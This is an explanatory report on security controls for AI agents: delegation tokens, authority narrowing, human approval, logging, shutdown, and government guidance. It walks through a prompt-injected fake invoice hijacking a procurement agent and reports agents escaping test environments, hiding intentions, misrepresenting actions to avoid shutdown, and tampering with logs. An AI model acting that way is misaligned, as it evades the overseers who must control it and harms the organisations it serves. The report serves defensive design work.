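ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may start sub-agents or follow long delegation chains that operators cannot always see. They want organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". The agencies probably want every delegation to have approval, an expiry time and a record, although read literally, the wording would let an agent delegate without approval if it set a timer and kept a record.

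Approval can be given in advance so that nobody is interrupted. For example, an administrator could allow the procurement agent to pass invoices to one particular checking agent and no other. The agencies also suggest dividing work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and setting an expiry time on anything one role delegates to another. They do not set a maximum length for a delegation chain or specify what the record should contain.

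### How token exchange works

Suppose Ben, a finance officer, asks the procurement agent to pay this week's invoices. The agent starts a sub-agent to check them against the purchase orders. If the sub-agent used the procurement agent's token, it could make payments too, and its actions would be logged as the procurement agent's. With token exchange, the sub-agent gets its own token.

1. The sub-agent authenticates to the token issuer with its own certificate.
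2. It sends the issuer two tokens. The subject token is the one the procurement agent received for Ben's job. The actor token identifies the sub-agent.
3. It names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
4. The issuer validates both tokens and checks whether this sub-agent may act for Ben. A field called "may_act" in the subject token can name a permitted actor, which is one way to record an administrator's approval.
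5. The issuer signs a new token and sends it to the sub-agent.

The main contents of the new token might look like this, with the expiry written as a clock time for readability:

```
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "aud": "invoice-system",
  "scope": "invoices.read orders.read",
  "exp": "10:20",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "sub" field at the top names the person whose authority the agents are using. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent making the request, and the "act" inside it names the previous agent in the chain. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost one.

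The standard leaves many decisions to the issuer. In an example by Jones and colleagues, a request without an actor token results in impersonation, and even when a request includes one, the issuer may decide not to record the actor. They also warn that if an issuer doesn't authenticate the program making the request, a thief could exchange one stolen token for others. A company that wants delegation chains recorded should therefore set its issuer to authenticate every requester, refuse requests without an actor token and always record the actor in the "act" field.

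### Only the current actor counts

The standard requires the invoice system to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor (the invoice checker) when deciding whether to allow the request. Earlier actors are "informational only".

Suppose the security team discovers at 10:10 that an attacker controls the procurement agent. The sub-agent's token lists the procurement agent as an earlier actor, but the invoice system must not refuse the sub-agent's request for that reason. Cancelling the procurement agent's token is not enough, because a token exchange does not link the old token to the new one, and the standard does not require a cancellation to carry over. The sub-agent's token will work until 10:20 unless the company cancels it or blocks the sub-agent.

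The issuer is better able to act on the history. It can refuse to exchange any more tokens that came through the procurement agent. It can also keep a list of the tokens it has already issued in such exchanges, so that the company can cancel them.

The "act" field shows an investigator that the procurement agent came before the invoice checker, but it contains only identities, so it does not show what rights the procurement agent held or when they expired. To record who gave what to whom, the issuer has to log each exchange with the rights it granted, the expiry time and the identifier of the earlier token. The issuer writes the whole chain and the agents do not sign it, so anyone who controls the issuer could invent a chain that leads back to Ben.

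Even an accurate chain does not settle who is to blame, because Ben, whose name is at the top, may not have known that the sub-agent existed. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, which is better than working them out from a token after something has gone wrong.

### The rule for narrowing authority

Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, each time one principal passes it to another. Engineers call this attenuation. The rule has two parts:

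```
new rights = rights requested ∩ rights the previous principal held
new expiry = no later than the previous expiry
```

The symbol ∩ means the rights that appear in both sets. For an amount of money, the result is the smaller of the two figures. If every exchange follows the rule, no agent can have a right that the person at the start of the chain did not have.

Suppose Ben approves the job at 10:00 and makes his authority available for an hour.

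| Principal | Asks for | Receives | Payment limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, the finance officer | (Starts the chain) | Read invoices, orders and contracts; make payments | £10,000 | 11:00 |
| Procurement agent | Read invoices and orders; make payments up to £5,000; edit the supplier register; until 11:30 | Read invoices and orders; make payments | £5,000 | 11:00 |
| Invoice-checking sub-agent | Read invoices, orders and contracts; until 10:20 | Read invoices and orders | No payments | 10:20 |

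The procurement agent cannot edit the supplier register, because Ben can't. It also requested access for half an hour longer than Ben had, so the issuer cut its expiry time to 11:00. The sub-agent cannot read contracts even though Ben can, because the procurement agent between them never received that right. An attacker who steals the sub-agent's token can read invoices and orders until 10:20 but cannot pay anyone.

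The rule sets a maximum and does not guarantee least privilege. If a malicious invoice hijacks the sub-agent and the sub-agent requests permission to pay up to £8,000, the rule still allows £5,000, because the procurement agent held that much. The issuer also needs a separate limit for each agent. If the invoice-checking sub-agent's role includes no payments, the issuer should not grant it permission to pay, whatever it requests or the procurement agent holds.

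The rule also does not divide a budget between agents. If the procurement agent gave each of three payment agents its full £5,000 limit, together they could pay £15,000, which is more than Ben's own limit. The payment system therefore still needs to keep a running total for the whole job.

Limiting a sub-agent's rights also does not make its answers reliable. A hijacked invoice checker cannot send money, but it can report that the fraudster's account is correct. The procurement agent may accept this report and make the payment with its own valid authority. The payment system should still compare the account with the supplier register.

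### The unfinished standards

RFC 8693 does not impose the narrowing rule. It suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, and otherwise leaves these decisions to whoever runs the issuer. NIST's post points to three newer pieces of work at the IETF, the body that develops many internet standards.

The first is Transaction Tokens, which keep the details of a request fixed as it passes through a company's services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) gives the example of an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. A gateway exchanges the customer's ordinary token for a signed transaction token that contains the customer's identity, the action, the share and the quantity. Each service passes it on unchanged, so a compromised service can't turn 100 shares into 1,000 without invalidating the signature. The token should last for minutes at most, but a thief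 who copies it can use it before it expires unless services refuse transaction identifiers they have already seen.

This suits a stock order better than an agent that works out its next step as it goes. A service can ask for a replacement token with new details, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that this can defeat the purpose of transaction tokens, and they advise issuers to limit the number of replacements. A replacement is not allowed to expand the permitted actions, as the narrowing rule requires, but it can expire later than the token it replaces, which breaks the rule's second half. For example, an agent with a five-minute token from 10:00 could replace it at 10:04, 10:08 and 10:12, and would then have access until 10:17. A company that wants to follow the full rule has to set its issuer never to extend the expiry time.

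The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* describes an architecture in which running programs convey their identity and the security context of their work to one another. Separate drafts cover mutual TLS, signed web requests and a signed proof that a program can send with a request. WIMSE would help the token issuer verify which sub-agent is requesting a token, but the issuer would still have to decide what the sub-agent may do.

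*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how one application can use another on an employee's behalf. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. Many companies already have an identity provider, a service through which employees sign in to all their applications. In this design, the identity provider also approves connections between those applications. If Ben's agent needs his calendar, it asks the identity provider for a signed grant, then exchanges that grant for a token from the calendar application's own issuer.

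Ben doesn't have to approve anything at the calendar application. The company can see and control the connection, which it couldn't if Ben had linked the two applications himself. But Ben may not know that the connection exists, so the company's policy has to take the place of his consent. The draft also has no rules yet for naming the agent in the grant. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might combine a valid token for the user with an unrelated actor token to obtain more authority than that actor should have.

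| Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transaction Tokens | The working group had agreed on the July draft and planned to submit it for approval in December |
| WIMSE architecture | Still a draft, with a new version in July |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Still a working-group draft in October; the May version was due to expire on 22 November |

Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so an expiry date does not mean that the group has abandoned the draft. Parecki (2026) said that the May version incorporated feedback from several implementers, which suggests that companies were already building it.

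### Why chains between organisations are harder

Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls. To place an order directly with Northfield Paper's ordering system, the procurement agent needs a token from Northfield's issuer. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get one.

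1. The agent sends its token to the company's issuer and asks for a grant addressed to Northfield's issuer.
2. The company's issuer checks the request and signs a short-lived grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to Northfield's issuer.
4. Northfield's issuer verifies the signature, works out which of its own accounts corresponds to Ben, and issues a token for the ordering system.

The Identity Assertion grant is a more detailed version of this method. The method is closer to completion than the three items in the table. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reports that the IETF's steering group approved it and that it was waiting for final editing in October.

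**Separate issuers.** Northfield's issuer must already trust the company's public key, and somebody has to set up and maintain that relationship. For 50 companies to accept one another's agents, they would need 1,225 such relationships. A reader of NIST's post who works at Hushmesh pointed out that an organisation that accepts another's agent also depends on the other's operators, key management and policy systems, and these dependencies accumulate.

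The two issuers also have to agree on what permissions mean. Schwenkschuster and colleagues require issuers to check that a request does not exceed the original token's scopes, but they do not define a format for passing on the details. The company may have limited its agent to £5,000 an order, while Northfield's system has only a permission to "place orders". An issuer cannot work out how two sets of rights overlap if it doesn't know how one translates into the other. It should refuse the request, but a developer in a hurry may map the limited right to the unlimited one.

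Protecting privacy also shortens the record. A company should not send a supplier more about its staff and internal systems than the supplier needs, so its issuer may remove the names of earlier agents from the grant. DeCock describes a proposal that does this by keeping transaction tokens inside the company and sending out only a reduced grant. An investigator at Northfield would then see only one link of the chain and need the company's logs for the rest. The two companies could agree on a shared reference number for each transaction to match their records.

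If the company revokes the agent's access, Northfield's issuer is not automatically notified. Suppose the procurement agent receives a fifteen-minute token at 10:00. At 10:14 it uses that token to get a grant from the company's issuer, and exchanges the grant for a fifteen-minute token from Northfield. The company revokes the agent's access at 10:16, but nobody tells Northfield. At 10:28 the agent can still use Northfield's token to get a fifteen-minute token from a delivery firm, which works until 10:43. If each issuer had kept to the original expiry time, all access would have ended by 10:15.

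The grant's expiry does not solve this, because it only limits how long the agent has to exchange the grant for a token. In one example by Parecki and colleagues, the grant expires in less than 17 minutes, but the token the client gets in exchange lasts 24 hours. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second issuer not to provide refresh tokens, because a client could use them to keep getting new tokens after the user had logged out or lost access in the first organisation.

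A faster method is for the organisations to notify each other. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) standardises messages such as "this session has been revoked" or "this credential has changed". DeCock reports that CAEP leaves implementers many choices, and that the OpenID Foundation scheduled a members' vote for autumn 2026 on a stricter profile to make different products work together. Every organisation in the chain would have to support the messages and act on them. If Northfield received a message but did not pass it on, the delivery firm would carry on as before.

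A task can change after a person has agreed to it. Ben asked the agent to reorder paper. Northfield is out of stock, so its ordering system suggests a twelve-month supply contract with a partner firm, and the agent passes the job to the partner's sales agent. Each token may be valid and each set of rights no wider than the last, but Ben never agreed to a twelve-month contract. One reader of NIST's post objected that every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while the organisation loses track of whether the work matches the original intent.

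The narrowing rule does not detect the change, because it compares rights, not purposes. A permission to "place orders" covers both the ream of paper and the contract. The company could put more of the purpose into the permission, such as "order up to 200 reams of paper, one delivery, from Northfield". A different supplier or a longer commitment would then need a new grant. This works if the company can predict which changes matter, and if the partner's issuer recognises and enforces the same limits.

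### Proposals and tests

Engineers disagree about whether existing standards are enough. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying WIMSE and OAuth to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) takes a similar approach. It uses the "act" field to name the agent inside a transaction token and needs no new type of token.

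McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that no specification defines a consistent way to use "act" across different types of token. A service might find the agent's name in one type of token and miss it in another. Reece (2026) goes further in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, arguing that existing mechanisms were meant for one trust domain and a small number of hops, and cannot adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly between independent organisations.

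These four documents are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. Kasselman and colleagues seem to be right about a single company, since an issuer that supports token exchange could handle Ben's example today, with the narrowing rule as a local policy. Reece's objection is stronger for the order to Northfield, where no single company controls what permissions mean or how revocations spread.

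*Implementation Status of OAuth Identity Chaining and Transaction Tokens* (Agnihotri, 2026) reports on an open-source implementation of both drafts. The paper matches each binding section of the drafts to the code and describes the tests that cover it. This is good evidence that developers can build the standards as written. However, such tests check whether software follows a specification, which a hijacked agent can also do.

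A company can test the remaining risks on its own chain. It can give the invoice checker a malicious invoice and see whether the sub-agent can obtain a payment token. It can also withdraw Ben's authority during a job and measure how long Northfield's ordering system keeps accepting the agent's requests.

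## Human approval, logs and stopping an agent

If Northfield's partner offers a twelve-month contract instead of one delivery of paper, the agent's software can pause and prompt Ben for a decision, since no token can show whether he wants the contract. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval for actions that have a high impact, would have serious consequences if done wrongly, or are hard to reverse. Their examples are system resets, deleting critical records, and sending data out of the organisation's network (network egress).

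The term "network egress" literally covers every email the procurement agent sends to a supplier. A company would have to narrow the term, perhaps to emails with a contract attached or emails to addresses the agent has never written to.

### Who decides what needs approval

The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For example, a draft email is easy to delete, but a company may never recover money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer.

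If the agent made this decision, an attacker would only have to make an action look routine. The model already treats the fake invoice for account 8820 as an ordinary bill from a regular supplier. The gateway in front of the payment system should therefore apply the rule and hold the order until a person approves it.

The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This is compatible with the ban as long as agents can request extra approvals but can't skip required ones. It isn't a dependable safeguard, though, because a model can be wrong without indicating uncertainty. The agencies note that developers typically train LLMs to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

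### Approval by several agents

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies recommend approval by multiple agents. For high stakes, they want a person to approve the action as well. They do not define either level or specify how many agents have to agree. A company might apply the idea to its procurement agent like this:

| Stakes | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read an invoice | None |
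| Moderate | Pay £4,800 to a supplier's registered account | Two other agents |
| High | Change a supplier's bank details | Two other agents and Alice, the purchasing manager |

The value of the extra agents depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each of the two misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1% of them. If they run on the same model and read the same invoice, the same text may mislead both, and the share that both miss could be close to 10%.

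The company could make the agents more independent by using different models, or by showing one of them the order and the supplier register but not the invoice. Extra agents are most useful for questions of judgement, such as whether an office of 30 people needs 500 reams of paper.

They also hold up legitimate work. If each agent wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate actions, again independently, nearly 10% will be refused by at least one of them. Out of 400 legitimate actions a day, that is 39, and a person will probably have to review them.

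### Consent fatigue

NIST warned in August that relying too heavily on human approvals brings "a severe risk of consent fatigue". People who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, to keep the work moving.

NIST compares this to "bombing" in multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which a user confirms each login on a phone. An attacker who has the user's password repeatedly tries to log in, flooding the phone with prompts until the user blindly approves one.

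The comparison is not exact, because someone who hasn't tried to log in should refuse every prompt, whereas nearly all of an agent's requests are legitimate. A reviewer who has correctly clicked "allow" 300 times has good reason to expect the next request to be fine too, so the habit of approving may be even harder to break.

Suppose the procurement agent takes 400 actions a day and Alice spends 30 seconds reviewing each. That takes her 200 minutes, and a second similar agent would leave her little time for anything else. If the company flags only 2% of the actions for approval, she has eight to review. She could spend five minutes on each, long enough to phone a supplier about new bank details, and finish in 40 minutes.

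Fraud is also less rare among the requests she sees if she reviews only those the company's rule flags. If two fraudulent orders arrive in a month of 20 working days and the rule flags both, they are two of the 160 requests she reviews, rather than two of 8,000.

However, the rule has to flag the right actions. For the fake invoice, it has to flag any payment to an account missing from the supplier register, whatever the amount.

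The request also has to show Alice what is wrong. "Pay Northfield Paper £4,800 for invoice 1207?" looks routine. She is much more likely to notice the fraud if the screen shows account 8820 next to the registered account, 3391, with a warning that they differ. She should then call Northfield on the phone number in the register, because the one on the invoice may be the fraudster's.

Careless approvals also weaken accountability, which is one reason for requiring human approval. If Alice clicks "allow" without reading, the log shows that she authorised the payment to account 8820, although she never noticed the account number.

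NIST bases its warning on experience with login prompts and gives no figures on how carefully people review agents' requests. A company can collect its own figures by mixing test requests in with real ones and counting how often reviewers approve them. A test request could be an order to pay an unregistered account, with the payment system set never to pay that account. This fits the agencies' advice to assess regularly whether agents can bypass safeguards, including human approval.

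### Approving a plan in advance

A person can also reduce the number of requests by approving a plan before the agent starts. NIST calls such plans "flight plans" and reports that AI model providers are working on them. For Ben's weekly invoices, a plan could work as follows.

1. The agent proposes to read this week's invoices, compare them with the purchase orders, and pay those that match. It will pay only registered accounts and no more than £18,000 in total.
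2. Ben approves the plan.
3. The gateway stores the plan and compares each of the agent's requests with it.
4. If a request falls outside the plan, such as a payment to account 8820, the gateway holds it and asks Ben.
5. The plan expires at the end of the day.

Ben answers one request instead of dozens. The gateway has to enforce the plan, because a model that treats a fake invoice as real may also treat paying it as part of the plan.

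Ideally the agent writes the plan before it reads any invoices, so that a fraudster's text cannot influence the plan. But the agent doesn't yet know what the invoices contain, so it can only describe the payments in general terms. If the plan is just "pay this week's invoices", it allows the payment to account 8820.

Plans suit repetitive work. They work less well if Ben asks the agent to find out why a delivery went missing, because each step depends on the result of the last one. The agent would need either a very broad plan or repeated approval from Ben.

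### What a log has to record

When approval fails, the company depends on its logs to work out what happened. The agencies want agents to produce logs by default, recording the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved and the results in a form people can read. They also want a unified log of exchanges between agents.

They do not list the fields that would connect an action to an agent, a grant of authority and a person. For the fraudulent payment, an entry could contain:

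| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Job | A number that every system uses for this job |
| Agent | The procurement agent, its key, and the versions of its model and instructions |
| Grant | The token's identifier, its limits and expiry time, and the identifier of the token it came from |
| Person who started the job | Ben |
| Person who approved the action | Alice, with a copy of what her screen showed |
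| Action and result | £4,800 to account 8820; paid at 10:02 |
| Source | The email and invoice that the agent had read |

An investigator can use the job number to match the payment system's records to those of the token issuer and the gateway. The grant shows whether the agent stayed within its authority or somebody had given it too much. The copy of Alice's screen shows whether she could have noticed the wrong account.

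The company has to record all this as it happens, because an investigator can't fill a gap later by running the agent again. An agent may act differently on the same prompt. The company should also keep the signed order, in case it has to show evidence to an outsider.

### Keeping agents away from their logs

The agencies recommend isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. With write access, a hijacked agent could delete the record of a payment or add a false record of Alice's approval. The gateway, the token issuer and the payment system should therefore write the log entries. A separate program can collect the model's input and output text and store it where the agent can't reach it.

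Some agents, like the patching agent in the agencies' example, do administrative work that gives them access to other systems' logs. The agencies want organisations to quarantine every request to delete logs or audit records until a person reviews and approves it. The reviewer could then question a request to delete firewall logs as part of a security patch.

The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the procurement agent reports twelve payments and the payment system recorded thirteen, the company should find out about the unreported payment. This works only if the payment system counts payments independently of the agent.

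### Long reasoning records

ASD's ACSC and its partners want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions. They acknowledge that this produces very large logs, which are often repetitive, loosely structured or of little use for oversight.

Much of the repetition arises because the software typically sends the model the whole context again at each step, including everything from earlier steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 words. The model reads 1,000 words at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 20,000 at the last. That makes 210,000 words in total, of which only 20,000 are new. Storing each new piece of text once and referring back to it afterwards would make the log less than a tenth as long without losing any information.

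Even 20,000 words is a lot to read about one job, so an investigator can start with the payment and work backwards to where the wrong account number first appears.

The reasoning may also be misleading. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. The payment system's records are better evidence of what the agent did, but the reasoning can help explain why. In this case it would probably show that the model believed the note about Northfield's new bank, so the company would know to look for other invoices from the same sender.

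### Stopping an agent

The agencies want organisations to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and to be able to interrupt it mid-task. The means of stopping an agent should be outside its own software. An attacker may control that software, and the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

To stop the procurement agent, the company could take these steps.

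1. The gateway refuses all its requests.
2. The token issuer stops giving it tokens and revokes those it holds, although some services may accept the old ones until they expire.
3. The company does the same for any sub-agents, which have tokens of their own.
4. The payment system holds any orders that it has accepted but not yet sent to the bank.
5. The security team saves the agent's context and memory, then shuts down the program.

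Blocking the agent's requests first stops it from paying more invoices while the team saves the evidence. Shutting down the program before then can destroy evidence that exists only in the computer's memory.

The company may be able to stop only some of the agent's work. The agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. If the problem is limited to payments, the agent could keep reading invoices while staff handle the payments. If an attacker may control the agent, the company should also block its access to the invoices, because they are confidential.

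The agencies also recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This restores the software but does not recover the £4,800. If the fraudster's email is still in the inbox, the restored agent may read it and make the payment again.

Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list an agent's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. Saul also advises them to prepare a decision tree that covers what they can isolate without disrupting the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. For example, if the procurement agent also orders parts for a factory, the company needs to know how long the factory can run without the agent.

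### The October 2026 incident practices

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which the federal government calls SI agents, on long tasks with limited human supervision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the practices followed a summer in which several AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

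An agent should be able to reach only the information, systems and tools that its task requires. Where possible, a strict network allow list should block every address not on it, and any necessary traffic should go through a monitored gateway. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. A forgotten password or an open connection is therefore a serious weakness even if no outside attacker knows about it.

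Organisations should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and build software to carry out those responses automatically. They need ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should practise using them. Johnson reports that executives should learn about the risks and then be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Before restarting, an organisation should verify and strengthen its containment.

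Organisations should collect, retain and analyse evidence of an incident. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists this before shutting down the unwanted activity, but it also says that organisations should consult and implement the practices continuously. They can therefore contain the agent and preserve evidence at the same time. Following the list as a strict sequence could leave a dangerous agent running while staff copy its logs.

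According to Johnson, the practices also include a caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read. A company with a few procurement agents has less data but could face the same problem if it logs all their reasoning.

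The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that victims remain exposed.

The fake invoice probably falls outside the document's definition of an SI control incident. The definition requires an agent to take significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and a footnote treats actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed. An unauthorised payment could count if the procurement agent found an old password and used it to make the payment on its own initiative. The NSA's press release (2026) uses a looser definition, covering significant actions with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent", which seems to include the fake invoice too.

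The document says its practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy agents, while the NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. A company that only runs a procurement agent can use the advice on access and shutdown directly. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the company has less need for the advice on preventing an agent from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

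More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include updating NIST's general incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A company investigating the payment to account 8820, for example, might have the payment records and the invoice but need the model provider to confirm which version of the model its agent was using.

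## How the guidance compares across governments

Most government publications on securing AI agents are non-binding advice. Australia, the United Kingdom, France and Germany all recommend limiting what AI systems can access and keeping people in charge of important decisions. They differ much more in how thoroughly they cover credentials, signing and delegation.

Two of the agencies behind the joint guidance have since separately issued shorter advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August. In the UK column below, "none reported" marks points that Mascellino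 does not mention.

| | Joint guidance | Australian notice | UK interim advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and date | Six agencies of five countries, 1 May 2026 | ASD, 24 July 2026 | NCSC, 20 August 2026 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, and due to be replaced |
| Audience | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Businesses of all sizes, infrastructure and government | Organisations that build or operate agents |
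| Agent identity | Own keys or certificate for each agent, and a trusted registry | Not covered | A distinct identity for each agent |
| Short-lived credentials | Expire when the job is complete; just-in-time for privileged actions | Not covered | Where possible |
| Signing | Signed commands, and integrity checks on task definitions | Not covered | None reported |
| Authorisation of each action | A central policy decision point checks every request | Not covered | None reported |
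| Delegation | Expiry times and a record of each grant | Not covered | None reported |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | For high-impact or sensitive actions | Human oversight of higher-risk activity |

### What the Australian notice leaves out

ASD's notice is about two pages long and sends readers to the joint guidance for the detail, so the gaps in the Australian column don't mean that ASD has changed its position. But ASD also wrote the notice for small businesses, and some of them will read nothing else. They will learn that an agent should have the minimum permissions for its task, but not that this is very hard to arrange if five agents share one API key.

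The incident behind ASD's notice may explain why it stresses isolation, monitoring and testing. OpenAI's models had found and exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, so ASD had good reason to focus on those measures. The NCSC was also responding to models that had taken unsanctioned actions, but it included identities and credentials. These matter because an agent that escapes its sandbox can do more damage if it has a key that works for months.

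In July, ASD indicated that the joint guidance's restriction to low-risk tasks is only a starting point. It recommended beginning with "clearly defined, lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy ...". On that reading, a company may eventually let an agent pay invoices, provided it has expanded the agent's role gradually and has evidence that its controls work.

ASD also wants defenders to use agents, which it calls a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defence. This is in tension with a rule about low-risk work, since an agent that defends a network may need access to its most sensitive systems. According to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*, the uses that ASD suggested for AI in an earlier paper include scanning source code, spotting odd behaviour and helping staff decide which incidents to handle first. An agent could do most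 of this with read-only access. The conflict becomes serious when the same agent is also allowed to install patches or shut off accounts.

### Credentials in the UK advice

The joint guidance tells organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and makes no exception. The NCSC wants short-lived credentials "where possible". This is weaker but more realistic, because some old systems accept only static keys. It also gives careless organisations an easy excuse, so a company that relies on the exception should be able to say when it expects to replace the old system.

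The NCSC is more thorough in another respect. Mascellino reports that the agency wants organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which programs use to log in to remote computers) and authenticated sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", everything the agent could damage if compromised.

For the procurement agent, that list might include the following:

- an API key for a delivery firm's tracking service
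- an OAuth grant that lets the agent read Ben's calendar
- an SSH key for the server that stores old contracts
- a browser session that is still logged in to a supplier's website

A company that listed only its tokens would miss the last two. The session is particularly easy to forget because it began when the agent logged in, and nobody issued it as a credential.

### Containing an agent and cutting it off

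The NCSC advises organisations to first ask how much autonomy a system needs, then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services, and choose extra controls on that basis. For riskier deployments, it recommends a robust sandbox with no network access by default. The organisation can then open particular connections through an allow list or a service-aware proxy.

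An allow list can let the procurement agent connect to Northfield Paper's website and block every other site. A service-aware proxy could let the agent read prices there but stop it from uploading a file. If a malicious invoice contained instructions to send Northfield its competitors' contracts, the proxy might stop the upload, but the allow list would not.

The agency also suggests running the agent, its supporting systems and the model in separate places where possible. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls that contain them, and advises organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

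Australia has paid more attention to the harness, the software around the model. In July the Australian Signals Directorate described several harnesses for security work, including OpenAI's Codex security harness, which reviews code and checks patches. It also described OpenHack, an open-source project from the security firm Hadrian that packages the steps of vulnerability hunting for existing coding harnesses to run. On 11 September the directorate published *Agentic AI harnesses*, which covers how a harness affects security, governance and operational risk, and gives practical measures for organisations adopting one.

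iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency also urges controls in the harness. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* takes a similar view of the underlying weakness, and describes language models as "inherently confusable". If nobody can make the model reliably ignore a fraudster's instructions, the software that carries out its requests is the obvious place to limit the damage.

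A harness can do this well if the attacker controls only the text the model reads. It is much less useful if the attacker has compromised the harness itself, so the company still needs the gateway in front of the payment system.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately in an emergency, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The joint guidance calls for ways to interrupt an agent but does not mention cutting this connection. Doing so prevents the agent from deciding on another step but does not stop a step already under way. If the model has just started a script that pays forty invoices, the script will keep running, and the company has to block the payments at the gateway.

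### Approval before an action, or supervision during it

All the governments that address the point want people involved in high-impact decisions, but some of their wording would allow quite different arrangements.

The joint guidance requires a person's approval before any high-impact action. The Australian notice also calls for approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, and adds that organisations should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary. The NCSC calls for human oversight of higher-risk activity, with a named responsible person, real-time monitoring and the ability to step in.

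Australia's guidance for its own government agencies calls for clear human accountability, with a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the agent work and intervenes if something looks wrong.

If the procurement agent pays a false invoice of £4,800 every ten seconds, and a supervisor takes two minutes to notice and stop it, twelve payments totalling £57,600 will already have gone out. If each payment needed approval, the agent would send nothing until somebody clicked "allow". Supervision is reasonable for work that staff can undo, such as sorting tickets or drafting orders. For bank transfers, the stricter rule in the joint guidance is better, despite consent fatigue.

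The same Australian guidance covers the whole life of an agent, including its memory, its exchange of data with other systems and its decommissioning, which the joint guidance neglects.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has also begun to address people who use agents at home. It wrote an August notice for individuals and families as well as organisations after an AI assistant changed gym bookings in ways its user had not approved. The notice applied the joint guidance's warning about agents that take shortcuts. A household cannot be expected to run a token issuer or a policy decision point, so most of the controls would have to come from the companies that sell the assistant and run the booking system.

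### Singapore, France and Germany

Singapore has two documents, issued by different bodies for different purposes. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) announced the final version of its addendum on agentic AI on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation in 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that CSA wrote the addendum for system owners to read alongside its existing guidelines on securing AI. The measures are voluntary.

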